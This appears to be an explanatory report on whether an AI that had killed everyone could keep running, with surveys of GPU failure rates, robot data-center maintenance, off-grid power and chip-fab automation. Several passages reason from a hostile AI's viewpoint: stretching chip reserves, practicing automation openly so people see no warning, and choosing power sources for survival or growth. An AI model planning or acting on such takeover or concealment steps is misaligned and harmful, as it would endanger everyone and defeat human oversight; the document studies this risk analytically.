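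A dead GPU can also make the working GPUs in its server unusable. If this happened every time in eight-GPU servers, a 9% annual failure rate per GPU would become 72% per server, and half the servers would be gone in a year. Software that could work around the dead GPU would avoid most of that loss.

### Would killing everyone be suicide for an AI?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself too, because it would lose the people who keep it running. The group was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has compared losing to a powerful AI with everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts estimates that GPUs last five to seven years and says that making new ones depends on engineers' tacit knowledge.

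The AI might be able to work all this out for itself, but AI Impacts argues that it couldn't be confident of that without trying, and that killing everyone first would mean "gambling its future on its own untested skills." Robots with excellent hands wouldn't be enough, since most people have excellent hands and still have to learn a trade. The AI could practice beforehand, but people could spot it running a chip factory or maintaining its own grid much more easily than they could tell whether it was lying about its goals.

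AI Impacts acknowledges that the argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals. An AI without such goals might not care whether it survived, though it would also have less reason to kill everyone.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, disputed a similar claim in an online discussion. Gwern argued that nuclear and hydroelectric plants can run unattended for weeks or months, and that solar panels and radioisotope generators, which turn the heat of radioactive decay into electricity, last indefinitely. Gwern added that AIs could store energy in advance or run parts of the grid through the many computers already connected to it, and that they would need only one working site to start from.

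A typical radioisotope generator produces a few hundred watts at most, less than a single top AI chip uses. Gwern also expects nuclear plants to last longer than the plant operators Una consulted did, who guessed a few days to a week. But Una assumed an empty control room, and an AI that had taken over the controls could respond to alarms. In another of Una's scenarios, where operators have time to prepare and stay at their posts, nuclear plants might run for a year or more. A plant controlled by an AI without hands would probably last somewhere in between.

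The point about an AI needing only one site is harder to answer. The collapse of the American grid wouldn't much affect an AI running on a few thousand GPUs next to a hydroelectric dam, at least until something at the dam broke.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, commented on the AI Impacts post that an AI would obviously need people for more than zero days, and that it would be interesting to know how many more. He thought the post did little to answer that because it hadn't tried to solve the problems from the AI's point of view, and so missed "obvious partial mitigations." The arithmetic supports him on chips. Companies may keep their GPUs for about five to seven years, but an AI that inherited far more GPUs than it needed could make its supply last much longer.

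An AI would still have to make new chips eventually. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. A 26-year reserve of chips might or might not last an AI that long.

The claim that people would notice the tests seems weaker to me than the claim about gambling.

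This argument holds for an AI that practices in secret. But if chipmakers and utilities hand their work over to AI to save money, as Cotra expects, AI will practice in the open, and nobody will have reason to see that as a warning.

### Survival times by layer

The measured figures below all come from systems with people on hand, so they probably overstate how long the equipment would last alone.

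| Layer | How long it might last without people | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grid as a whole | About a day in most places | Guess (SDStaff Una); in 2003 a grid collapsed within two hours of losing its alarms (measured, one case) |
| Coal plants | 12–18 hours | Guess (SDStaff Una) |
| Gas pipelines | 1–3 days | Guess (SDStaff Una) |
| Nuclear plants | A few days to a week; weeks or months | Guesses (SDStaff Una; Gwern) |
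| Hydroelectric plants | Days or weeks; weeks or months | Guesses (SDStaff Una; Gwern) |
| Fuel deliveries | Stop almost at once | Guess |
| Backup batteries | 15–30 minutes | Design figure (Agee) |
| Diesel generators | 12–48 hours on stored fuel | Design figures (Mission Critical; Microsoft) |
| Cooling | Minutes once the coolant stops; perhaps years before every backup pump fails | Guess |
| Rack switches | 0.051% fail each month | Measured at Alibaba (*The Ghost in the Datacenter*) |
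| Servers and other hardware | Half gone in 1.2–2.9 years at IBM's rates | Calculated from measured rates (*ReviveMoE*) |
| GPUs | Half gone in 8–22 years at Meta's rates | Calculated from measured rates (Tom's Hardware; Salpekar and colleagues) |

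## How much data-center upkeep can robots do?

A data center with no staff could keep running for much longer if robots repaired it. So far they do very little of that work. Software finds many of the faults, and robots at some sites move racks and track inventory, but technicians still make most of the physical repairs.

### What technicians do

Data-center upkeep ranges from pressing a power button to working out why a chiller has stopped. Robots do best at structured tasks, where the same objects are always in the same places and it is easy to tell whether the task is done. The table sorts the main tasks from most to least structured. The order is a judgment, since nobody has measured it.

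| Task | What it involves | How structured it is |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting servers | Pressing a button, or cutting the power and restoring it | Very: one motion in a known place |
| Finding faults | Reading test results and error logs, then choosing a part to fix | Very for familiar faults, much less for new ones |
| Reseating and swapping parts | Taking a part out and putting it back, or fitting a new one | Fairly: similar motions, but many kinds of part |
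| Cleaning optical connectors | Unplugging a fiber, cleaning and inspecting its tip, plugging it back in | Fairly: fixed steps, but very fine tolerances |
| Cabling | Running flexible cables past hundreds of others | Not very: cables bend, tangle and hide what is behind them |
| Servicing pumps, chillers, batteries and switchgear (the heavy switches that route power) | Inspecting, testing and replacing worn parts | Not very: the work follows a schedule, but equipment differs between sites |
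| Emergency electrical and cooling repairs | Making equipment safe, finding the cause, improvising a fix | Hardly at all |

Diagnosis is the most automated of the harder tasks. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google has run for six months on more than 50 AI clusters. Google takes a faulty machine out of service and stress-tests it for hours. An AI model combines the results with sensor readings, error logs and a map of how the parts connect, and estimates which of more than 100 replaceable parts are faulty. A technician then follows a repair plan for that type of part. For a processor, the plan is to reseat it, then replace it if that fails, then replace the motherboard. The tests run again after each attempt, and an expert takes over if too many attempts fail.

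Google compared the model with its older system of hand-written rules by randomly assigning machines to one or the other. On machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs, the model raised the share of diagnoses that needed no expert from 83.1% to 93.9% and cut average downtime by 18.3%. On a newer platform with Google's own TPU chips, the share rose from 72.9% to 82.8%.

New hardware is harder to diagnose because its faults are unfamiliar. When Nvidia's H200 came out, the model was right on 72% of repair jobs, and on 94% four months later. It learns partly from old repairs in which experts have labeled the faulty parts, and this labeling takes many months for each platform. A more general AI could probably take over the labeling, but someone would still have to pull out the faulty part.

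### Meta's robot trials

Meta is testing robots on that physical work, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED article based on interviews with current and former Meta workers. At Meta's campus in Altoona, Iowa, two dual-armed robots from Watney Robotics have been practicing cabling since June 2025. They are slower than technicians and work under supervision. Meta is also testing a Kinova Gen3 robotic arm to switch servers off and on. At its Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, ABB robots reseat components. Techstrong.it describes these as four-wheeled machines with six-axis arms.

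TechRepublic gives no success rates or repair times for any of the robots, so it is hard to tell how far behind technicians they are. Meta's inventory robot has a grayscale camera that can't distinguish a green light from a red one, so people still have to check some equipment. A better camera would fix that. The robot can also have trouble with corners and cables. Robots lose working time while they recharge, and workers have to move some of them between buildings by hand.

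Cabling looks like a deeper problem. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots aren't equipped for the intensive cabling in Nvidia's GB300 AI systems. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

An anonymous Meta worker estimated that a successful cable-swapping system could eventually remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles. The system doesn't work yet, and tbreak reports that Meta has not confirmed the figure or given a timetable. The estimate is a guess, but it comes from someone who knows the job, and it suggests that cable swaps take up most of the day in those roles.

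### Microsoft's self-maintaining data centers

Microsoft has published more about how its robots work. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, propose data centers in which software directs robots to make repairs, with no need to send a technician a ticket. They adapt the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars:

- **Level 0:** Technicians do everything by hand.
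- **Level 1:** Technicians operate machines that help them.
- **Level 2:** Robots do specialized tasks under supervision or by remote control.
- **Level 3:** Robots do whole tasks from start to finish with limited supervision.
- **Level 4:** Robots make every repair without supervision.

Microsoft's robots were between Levels 2 and 3 in 2024. Meta's Watney robots would count as Level 2. Hong and colleagues expect Levels 3 and 4 to be easier to reach once Level 2 works. That seems optimistic for Level 4, because it includes the rarest repairs, which robots have the fewest chances to practice. Even Level 4 isn't quite running without people, since staff elsewhere on the site may still oversee the robots.

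The team started with network links because they fail often and the repairs follow a sequence. A technician first reseats the transceiver, the plug-in device that turns electrical signals into light, by pulling it out, waiting a few seconds and pushing it back in. This works surprisingly often. If the link fails again, the technician cleans the transceiver and the tip of the fiber. If that doesn't work, the technician replaces the transceiver and then the cable, which usually means laying new fiber beside and above the racks. If the link still fails, the technician replaces the network card or switch.

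Most repairs take days from start to finish, and Hong and colleagues think robots could cut that to minutes. Robots might also cause less disruption. When technicians push cables aside to reach a part, the movement can make neighboring links drop data, so one repair can lead to several more. A robot that can identify which cables it is about to touch could signal the network to reroute traffic.

Microsoft built one robot that handles transceivers and another that cleans them. The cleaning robot inspects a cable's eight fibers in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, and the whole operation takes a few minutes. If it can't get the fiber clean enough, it sends a request for human help. The team didn't automate laying new fiber, so its robots cover only the early steps in the sequence.

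Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues tested the reseating step in *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments*. Their robot photographs the cables, builds a 3D model of them, and plans a path that pushes some of them aside. It succeeded in 92.6% of 1,000 simulated scenes and 25 of 30 real trials (83.3%). Most failures were at the edges of the switch, where ties bundle the cables together. The trials used a single row of cables, and many real racks are more crowded.

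Microsoft's *CRAFT*, an undated project page, describes later work in which one robot arm parts the cables with a tool modeled on chopsticks while another inserts the transceiver. Microsoft also says its robots have removed and replaced every connector on a switch for Nvidia's GB200 system. It reports a "high success rate" but gives no number. This doesn't necessarily contradict Meta's view of the GB300, because replacing the connectors on one switch is a much smaller job than cabling a whole system.

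A test by the chipmaker Analog Devices shows how fragile these skills can be. In *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm had to unplug a fiber connector from a mock rack, wipe it on a pad and plug it back in. Every other port was empty. The best of six setups scored 76%, but that figure averages its scores on the grasping and reinserting steps. The paper's other figures imply that it completed the whole job in only 26 to 31 of 48 attempts. The robot once failed because somebody had removed a red plastic block from the background.

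The same experiment also gives some reason for optimism. The robot learned each step from only about 100 demonstrations, so an operator could retrain it on site when the equipment changed. Adding a second camera raised the score from 36% to 76%.

### Needing fewer repairs

Operators could also make repairs easier for robots by changing the equipment. Hong and colleagues note that large data centers use dozens of transceiver designs. The electrical contacts are standard, but the end that a technician grips varies in shape, color and stiffness. Standardizing it would help robots a great deal and reduce performance only slightly. The researchers also argue for small robots designed for particular jobs rather than humanoids, because technicians' hands are too big for some of the gaps between cables. If people never had to enter the halls, designers could also pack the equipment more densely.

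*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) takes redesign much further. Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, models a data center in orbit, where technicians would be extremely expensive. It would deliver one megawatt of computing power through about 200 identical cartridges that robots can replace, grouped into ten units, with an eleventh unit in reserve. The robots would do about 400 standard jobs a year, taking 560–700 hours. These are calculations for a design that nobody has built.

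The other approach is to leave broken equipment where it is and rely on spares. This suits GPUs because there are many of them and software can move work from one to another. At the 9% annual failure rate from Meta's Llama 3 training, a site would have to start with 57% more GPUs than it needs to have full capacity after five years without replacing any. At the 3.2% rate implied by Meta's newer figures, it would have to start with 17% more. Operators have avoided spares on that scale because of the cost. Hong and colleagues call it impractical to have a spare for every network link or a spare memory module for every GPU.

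A whole data center can have a backup too. Meta (2026) describes tests of how its systems perform when a data center loses power without warning. Moving the work to another site keeps a service running, but somebody still has to repair the building.

Spares also don't remove the need to install new machines. In Turyshev's model, random failures and worn-out parts account for about 70 of the 400 jobs a year. The rest are planned upgrades. An AI that didn't care about the latest chips could skip many of those, but one that wanted to grow would have to install servers in new buildings.

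Robots already do some of the construction work. Ten 72-ton robots are driving nearly 1,000 steel beams a day into the ground at a Louisiana solar site that will help power Meta's Hyperion data center, according to *Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (Ticong, 2026). Driving beams is among the most repetitive construction tasks. Fitting out the data center's halls involves much more cabling, which is the hardest repair task for robots. Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* sets the goal of robots that handle hardware throughout its life, from assembling the racks to taking them out of service.

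### How much work 80% automation would leave

Automating 80% of repair tickets would probably remove less than 80% of the work, because robots are likely to get the quick jobs first.

Consider an invented site with 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers and 10,000 repair tickets a year. That is roughly the number it would have if it matched Meta's recent rate of training interruptions and each one led to a ticket. Suppose the tickets divide up as follows:

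- 8,000 simple reseats and swaps take half an hour each, or 4,000 hours in total.
- 1,500 cleaning and cabling jobs take two hours each, or 3,000 hours.
- 500 unusual faults take ten hours each, or 5,000 hours.

Robots take over the simplest tickets first, and a person spends six minutes supervising each one.

| Tickets automated | Tickets left for people | Repair hours left | Supervision hours | Total staff-hours |
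|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 |
| 80% | 2,000 | 8,000 | 800 | 8,800 |
| 95% | 500 | 5,000 | 950 | 5,950 |

Automating 80% of the tickets cuts staff-hours by only 27%, and automating 95% cuts them by about half. The site might not be able to cut its staff even that far, because keeping one person there around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, however little there is to do. The example also leaves out the crews who maintain power and cooling.

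These percentages include only the tickets that robots finish, so robots would have to attempt more. At the 83.3% success rate from Microsoft's reseating trials, they would have to attempt 96% of all tickets to finish 80%. Finishing 95% would require second attempts.

Retries help most when failures are random. Four independent tries, each with an 83.3% chance of success, would leave fewer than one job in 1,000 unfinished, which is about the limit Turyshev sets for jobs that need outside help. But Microsoft's failures occurred mostly at the crowded edge ports, where a robot that has failed once is more likely to fail again.

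### What would be left for people

Plant-room work is probably the hardest to hand over to robots. Neither Meta's trials nor Microsoft's papers include replacing a pump, repairing a chiller or working on switchgear. The closest task is inspection. Fortune (2026) reports that data-center customers want four-legged robots such as Boston Dynamics' Spot to look for hazards, including puddles and leaks. This could catch a leak early, but someone would still have to close the valve and replace the pipe.

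Some of this work could become routine. A robot could replace a pump if the pump slid out on rails and had self-sealing connectors. Emergencies are harder to plan for. After an electrical fire or a burst pipe, the equipment may no longer match its drawings, and a robot trained on intact parts may not recognize damaged ones. Each of these failures can stop thousands of working chips, but they are rare, so robots would have little data to learn from.

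Large sites would have unresolved jobs more often. At 400 jobs per megawatt per year, one unresolved job in 1,000 is less than one a year for a one-megawatt site but more than one a day for a one-gigawatt site. Turyshev's cost model includes occasional human visits at tens of megawatts and permanent staff starting somewhere between several hundred megawatts and a gigawatt. People are much cheaper to employ on Earth than in orbit, so companies here have even more reason to keep some staff. These are reasons of cost, however, and an AI with no people left would have to manage without them at any cost.

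Meta still expects to need skilled workers. It has started programs to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year. Many of them may build data centers rather than maintain them, so this is only weak evidence about upkeep.

The tier is adequate in Cotra's sense if machines alone produce any output at all, so the answer depends on what counts as output. If it is computing, any unstaffed data center passes until the power or cooling fails. If it is repairs, software already passes by resetting faulty GPUs. A more useful test is whether machines could keep some of the servers running indefinitely, given electricity and spare parts from outside. Data centers don't appear to pass that test yet, because the robots in these trials need supervision and none can restore a hall that has lost its cooling. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicts that AI agents left to do AI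 research alone today would get "catastrophically stuck" within weeks. Robots left alone in a data center would probably last longer before getting stuck, most likely on a pump or breaker they couldn't fix.

An operator could test this by keeping all its technicians out of one hall for a year. But it could choose the hall that suited the robots best, such as a small one with standard connectors, plenty of spare GPUs and pumps on rails. That hall might pass the test years before robots could maintain an ordinary one.

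## What would it take to run and repair power supplies without people?

A data center maintained by robots would still need electricity. Operating a power plant mostly means watching automatic controls, and an AI could probably do much of that already. Inspecting, overhauling and fueling the plant, and replacing its largest parts, are much harder to do without people.

### Who does the work now

| Source | Who runs it | Regular physical work | Main things bought in |
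|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | Automatic controls and a small crew | Inspections about once a year, larger overhauls every few years | Gas, blades, combustion parts, transformers |
| Nuclear | Licensed operators, at all hours | Refueling every 18–24 months, with hundreds of temporary workers | Fuel assemblies, pumps, transformers |
| Hydro | Often a distant control room | Clearing debris, servicing gates, rewinding generators every few decades | Windings, bearings, transformers |
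| Solar with batteries | Mostly software | Swapping failed electronics, cleaning panels, freeing stuck trackers | Panels, battery cells, inverters, transformers |

Hydroelectric plants need the least attention, but they can only be built where there is a suitable river. Nuclear plants need refueling so rarely that an AI could stockpile years of fuel, though loading it is a complicated job inside a radioactive building.

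Gas turbines wear out faster because their parts sit in extremely hot gas. According to TWI's *What are the factors influencing maintenance intervals for gas turbines*, most manufacturers recommend inspecting the combustor after 8,000 operating hours and the parts in the path of the hot gas after 24,000. These are "equivalent" hours, which count starts and sudden stops as extra wear. A turbine running continuously would reach the first inspection in 11 months and the second in under three years. The rotor lasts much longer. Combined Cycle Journal's *Are your GE B/E-Class hot parts and rotor* puts GE's default rotor inspection interval at 200,000 hours (about 23 years of continuous running) or 5,000 starts.

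Manufacturers set turbine inspection intervals to catch damage early, so a turbine wouldn't necessarily fail the day it missed an inspection. But an AI keeping it running would eventually have to open it, replace worn parts and reassemble it. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, warns that improper reassembly can cause catastrophic failure and kill people. A skilled crew can do the work quickly. Combined Cycle Journal's *V94/84.2, V94/84.3A GAS TURBINES* describes an 11-day major overhaul in Dubai, thought to be the fastest in the world for that type of turbine.

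Planned maintenance also causes most of the downtime. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) uses common estimates that a modern gas plant is down 7% of the time for scheduled maintenance and 2% for unexpected outages. A data center with one such plant and no backup would be without power for about 33 days a year. The 2% may be too low for older equipment, since breakdowns kept 9.2% of American conventional generation out of service in 2025.

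### Turbine blades, transformers and power electronics

A plant can keep spare bolts and filters in a storeroom, but it depends on distant factories for its largest and most specialized parts. For example, foundries cast many of the blades in the hottest section of a gas turbine as single crystals of nickel alloy, with narrow cooling channels inside, because the gas around them is hotter than the alloy's melting point. Renewable Energy Industry reports that the bottleneck in turbine production is increasingly components like these, more than final assembly. EPRI researchers told Power Magazine that bringing in new suppliers is a long-term process.

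Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, have taken about 90% of heavy-duty gas turbine orders since 2015, according to Argus Media. In July, GE Vernova (2026) had orders and reservations for 116 gigawatts of gas turbines and expected to reach an output of 20 gigawatts a year that quarter. It plans to make 24 gigawatts in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If output rises steadily between those dates, the company will clear that backlog around the end of 2030. This is consistent with *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026), which reports that the company was taking reservations for 2031. An executive at Mitsubishi Power also told S&P Global that deliveries take five years across the industry.

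Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, are needed almost everywhere on the grid. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, a US Department of Energy presentation (Pereira, 2026), says manufacturers make only about 1.3 large power transformers per design. The largest weigh around 400 tons. A robot that had learned to replace one transformer might find different dimensions and connections on the next, and a spare from a neighboring substation often wouldn't fit.

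An International Energy Agency survey found that buyers wait up to four years for large transformers and two to three years for cables, almost double the waits in 2021. pv magazine (2026) also gives four years as the upper end for transformers. Average waits are shorter. Power Magazine reports 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect a generator to the grid, based on a survey in the second quarter of 2025. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) gives an average of 44 weeks for switchgear in the same quarter.

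The shortage may be starting to ease. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* forecasts much new transformer manufacturing capacity in 2026, and Power Peak Digest reports that Rystad found wait times and prices have largely stopped rising.

These waits mostly reflect how many customers are in line, so they are a poor measure of how long an AI would need to make the same part. An AI with its own transformer factory could fill its own orders first. But if it had killed everyone, its factories would have no workers. In the United States it might also have too few factories, since E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* cites an estimate that imports supply 80% of the country's large high-voltage transformers.

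Solar sites don't use turbine blades, but they need inverters, which turn the direct current from panels into the alternating current that most equipment uses. Inverters contain power semiconductors, which are made in fabs. These semiconductors are much simpler than AI chips, but a solar-powered AI would still need some kind of chip industry to make them.

### Robots in solar fields and on power lines

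Solar construction has some of the most advanced robots in the power sector, because the same panel goes onto the same frame thousands of times. Four robots from Maximo, a company that grew out of the utility AES, installed 100 megawatts of panels with human crews at Bellefield, California. At their best, the crews placed 24 panels per person per hour, nearly twice the usual rate in the region, according to Robotics 24/7's *Maximo completes 100-megawatt robotic solar installation*. If each panel produces 600 watts, installing 100 megawatts at that speed would take about 7,000 person-hours.

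Electrek's *This friendly robot just installed 100 MW of solar power* reports that the newest Maximo robots place more than one panel a minute. If each robot works at that rate, 24 panels per person per hour implies at least two or three people working alongside it. An earlier version needed people partly because it couldn't drive itself and had to be towed down the rows by a tractor, according to The Robot Report. The robots install only the panels. Other machines can drive the foundation beams into the ground, as they are doing for Meta in Louisiana, but crews still do much of the wiring and testing.

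Australia's renewable energy agency is providing up to AU$32.3 million for factories that will make more robots to install solar panels and foundations, according to an October 2026 item on the page of PV Tech's article *AES launches 'first-of-its-kind', AI-driven solar installation robot*.

Robots do much less of the repair work. Drones photograph power lines and solar panels, and thin crawlers can inspect the gap inside a generator without anyone removing the rotor. A few machines also do physical work. Hydro-Québec's LineScout, which an operator controls remotely, rolls along live high-voltage lines and can tighten bolts or make temporary repairs to broken strands. In China, robots on bucket trucks connect wires to live local lines while crews supervise. None of these could put a fallen tower back up after a storm or move a 400-ton transformer.

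### A 100-megawatt data center

In *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable*, Vernon modeled a 100-megawatt data center with enough batteries to run for 18 hours. It needed 1,773 megawatts of solar panels to get through the darkest day of a sample year in Yuma, Arizona, and 4,216 megawatts in cloudier San Antonio. Letting diesel generators supply 1% of the year's electricity cut these figures to 526 and 851 megawatts.

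S&P Global's figures for West Texas scale to about 430 megawatts of panels and 1,440 megawatt-hours of batteries for a site this size. That system is smaller because its size is based on averages, and S&P Global says it would fall short during several cloudy days in a row. It would still cost more than twice as much as gas over 20 years.

The table uses Vernon's figures for Yuma. The gas plant has three 50-megawatt turbines, any two of which can carry the load. The other inputs are rough assumptions:

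- Gas turbines are 50% efficient, and each is out of service unexpectedly 2% of the time, for two days on average.
- Solar panels produce 600 watts each and need two hectares per megawatt. One in 2,000 fails each year.
- Inverters handle four megawatts each and fail every five years on average. Battery containers hold four megawatt-hours and fail every 20 years.

| | Gas | Solar, batteries and diesel | Solar and batteries only |
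|---|---|---|---|
| Land | A few hectares, plus wells and pipelines | 11 km² | 35 km² |
| Fuel | 450,000 m³ of gas a day | 2.4 million liters of diesel a year | None |
| Units to maintain | 3 turbines | 880,000 panels, 130 inverters, 450 battery containers | 3 million panels, 440 inverters, 450 battery containers |
| Failures a year | 11 turbine outages | 440 panels, 26 inverters, 23 containers | 1,500 panels, 88 inverters, 23 containers |

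Solar has far more failures, but each matters much less. Losing one panel in 880,000 makes no noticeable difference, and most repairs swap one standard unit for another. Robots are best at that kind of job, whereas overhauling a turbine is delicate work.

The gas plant would also need about three planned inspections a year. Even with people doing all the repairs, it would fall short of full power for roughly 80 hours a year, mostly when one turbine broke down while another was being serviced. A fourth turbine would cut that to about three hours.

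If nobody repaired anything, and every unexpected outage needed someone on site to fix it, the gas plant would drop below full power after about 12 weeks on average. The last turbine would stop after six months. The plant could run longer if the AI could restart some turbines remotely, but only while gas kept arriving. The solar site would lose half its inverters in about three and a half years, when it could still run roughly half its computers. By comparison, half the GPUs would still work after 7.7 years at the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 training. Dust, storms and stuck trackers would shorten the solar site's life, and a fire could spread from one battery container to others.

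The diesel would require deliveries, because a tank that could run the whole site for 48 hours would cover only about half of the diesel needed in an average year. Vernon suggests slowing the computers down on the darkest days instead. Human customers might object, but an AI working for itself could accept losing about 1% of its electricity. It could then use the smaller solar field without fuel.

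### How quickly could a solar system replace itself?

Eventually the AI would have to replace the panels too. Damon Binder, a physicist at the funder Coefficient Giving who discussed his work on Forethought's podcast, has studied how quickly a robot economy could do this. In the fourth part of a series on the industrial explosion, he calculates the energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to generate as much energy as it took to build:

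*T* = *E* / *P*,

where *E* is the energy needed to build the system and *P* is its average power output. If the system doesn't produce enough energy to build a copy of itself for a year, the economy can't keep doubling its power supply every month, however many robots it has.

Today's solar panels take about a year to pay back their energy. Most of their mass is there to help them survive outdoors for decades. Binder designs a system that lasts only one year and uses as little material as possible:

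- **Panels:** a plastic film with two very thin layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal. It weighs about 100 grams per square meter, and robots roll it out and staple it to the ground.
- **Wiring:** copper cables, converters with silicon switches, and aluminum lines for long distances.
- **Storage:** batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust.

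With storage and no long-distance line, building this takes about 0.37 megajoules per watt of average output. One watt of output produces that much energy in 370,000 seconds, so *T* is 4.3 days. Adding a 1,000-kilometer line raises *T* to 10.4 days.

Those figures leave out the factories that make the parts and the time that materials spend moving through them. With both included, Binder finds that the energy supply could double every 10 days without the line and every 16 days with it. These are lower bounds on the doubling time, because he assumes abundant robot labor and leaves out much of the time needed to move materials between factories. Even with a 12-day delay at every step, though, he finds that the doubling time would be only about a month.

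Some of the technology isn't ready. Perovskite cells of this type are not in large-scale production, and researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours. Binder also warns that robots and chips have longer supply chains than solar panels, so they could slow growth more than energy does.

The design would be a poor choice for an AI that only wanted to survive. By Binder's figures, a 100-megawatt data center would need about 3.4 square kilometers of film and 2,700 tonnes of batteries. The AI would have to replace all of it every year, which means more than 9,000 square meters of new film a day. Heavy panels that last 25 years would suit an AI with few robots and no solar factory much better. Thin film makes sense once the AI has enough robots and a solar factory, and wants to grow quickly.

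With current technology, gas is also better for growth. Binder calculates from US economic data that an economy in which robots do all the work could grow at a maximum rate of 1.15 a year with today's energy mix, doubling every seven months. If it ran on ordinary solar panels, the maximum would be 0.48 a year, doubling every 17 months. An AI aiming for fast growth might therefore start with fossil fuels, despite the extra maintenance.

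### Could one site manage before the grid does?

Some data centers are already trying to do without the grid, mainly because connecting to it takes years. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites counts of 59 planned sites, totaling about 90 gigawatts, that would generate some of their own power, and 12 projects that would use it as their main supply. But in July 2026 a small off-grid site in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and had to run on diesel. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

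Generating power on site replaces the utility's workers with other workers. An Ohio developer has hired Veolia to operate and maintain its 350-megawatt private grid, according to a July 2026 headline in Microgrid Knowledge's *Data Center Microgrids*. A gas-powered site also needs people to run the wells and pipelines that supply it.

Solar would let a site cut more of these ties. pv magazine USA's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024) reports that researchers found enough suitable land in the American Southwest for 1,200 gigawatts of off-grid systems. But those systems would keep gas as a backup, and the cheapest would get only 44% of their energy from solar. Companies are testing smaller off-grid systems, including one from Crusoe, Redwood Materials and Erthos described in Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence*.

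A solar site could avoid transformers. Panels, batteries and computers all use direct current, and Vernon proposes connecting them without converting it to alternating current. The proposed site would have ten independent blocks, each with more than 30 battery packs, so no single failure could shut it down. *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers* estimates that using direct current throughout would cut the cost of an off-grid solar system by 17% on average. Such a system would still need electronics to lower the voltage for the servers, but those are small enough for a robot to carry.

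Winter is a bigger problem for large sites, especially farther north. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* argues that batteries alone can't economically store energy from one season to the next for a one-gigawatt data center, and proposes storing hydrogen in underground salt caverns. That would add a new set of machines to maintain. An AI that could tolerate working more slowly in winter might not need them.

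A solar site in a desert could plausibly run without people, apart from deliveries of spare parts, years before the public grid could. Its designers could choose a few standard units and leave space for robots to reach them, while the grid has equipment of many ages and designs spread across continents. No site appears to run this way yet. Robots install panels with help from crews, but there is little evidence that they replace inverters or battery containers on their own.

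Running without deliveries would be much harder. A site could stockpile enough inverters and batteries to last perhaps a decade or two, although batteries age even in storage. After that, it would need factories for panels, cells and power semiconductors, and those factories would need electricity, materials and repairs.

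## Why is running a chip fab expected to be so hard to automate?

A solar site with no staff would eventually need new chips, both for its servers and for the electronics that handle its power. Leading fabs are already among the most automated factories in the world. The people who still work there mostly maintain equipment, diagnose problems and get new production lines working, and much of this depends on experience nobody has written down. A fab also depends on thousands of outside suppliers, which would still need people if the fab were fully automated.

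### What machines already do

Wafers travel around a modern fab in sealed pods. At TSMC's Arizona site, overhead tracks carry about 700 pods from machine to machine, according to Evertiq's *Inside Fab 21* (2026), and the site has about 3,000 engineers, technicians and support staff. Machines in TSMC's Taiwanese fabs also pack and unpack the wafers, which saves an average of 13 million manual tasks a year, according to TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer*.

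Older fabs are less automated. STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, plans to put more than 100 humanoid robots into its factories over the next few years, and has shown one loading a wafer carrier into a machine. Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe* notes that these factories are far behind the newest fabs, where specialized equipment does the loading and people are barely present in the cleanroom.

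Software also adjusts the machines. Each step has a recipe, a list of settings such as temperature, gas flow and time. After a run, instruments measure the wafer and a controller corrects the recipe. A common rule is

*u*′ = *u* − λ(*y* − *T*) / *b*,

where *u* is the old setting, *u*′ the new one, *y* the measured result, *T* the target, and *b* how much the result changes per unit of the setting. λ is a number between 0 and 1 that stops the controller from overreacting. Suppose a film should be 100 nanometers thick but comes out at 102, and the machine deposits 2 nanometers a second. With λ at 0.5, the next run is half a second shorter.

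ASML sells lithography software that makes corrections for each exposure. A TSMC executive has described running the company's American plant remotely from Taiwan, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Can Control U.S. Plant Remotely From Taiwan With AI Help*.

A controller like this is good at correcting slow drift. If a seal is leaking, the controller may only hide the fault for a while, and someone still has to replace the seal.

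Small faults matter because a wafer goes through so many steps. If each of 500 steps has a 99.9% chance of leaving a chip undamaged, about 61% of the chips will work. At 99% per step, fewer than 1% will. The share that work is called the yield, and engineers spend much of their time trying to raise it.

### What people still do

Etching slowly wears away parts inside the machines, and other processes leave deposits on the chamber walls. Technicians regularly open the machines, clean them, replace worn parts, close them up and run test wafers before production resumes. The industry calls this preventive maintenance.

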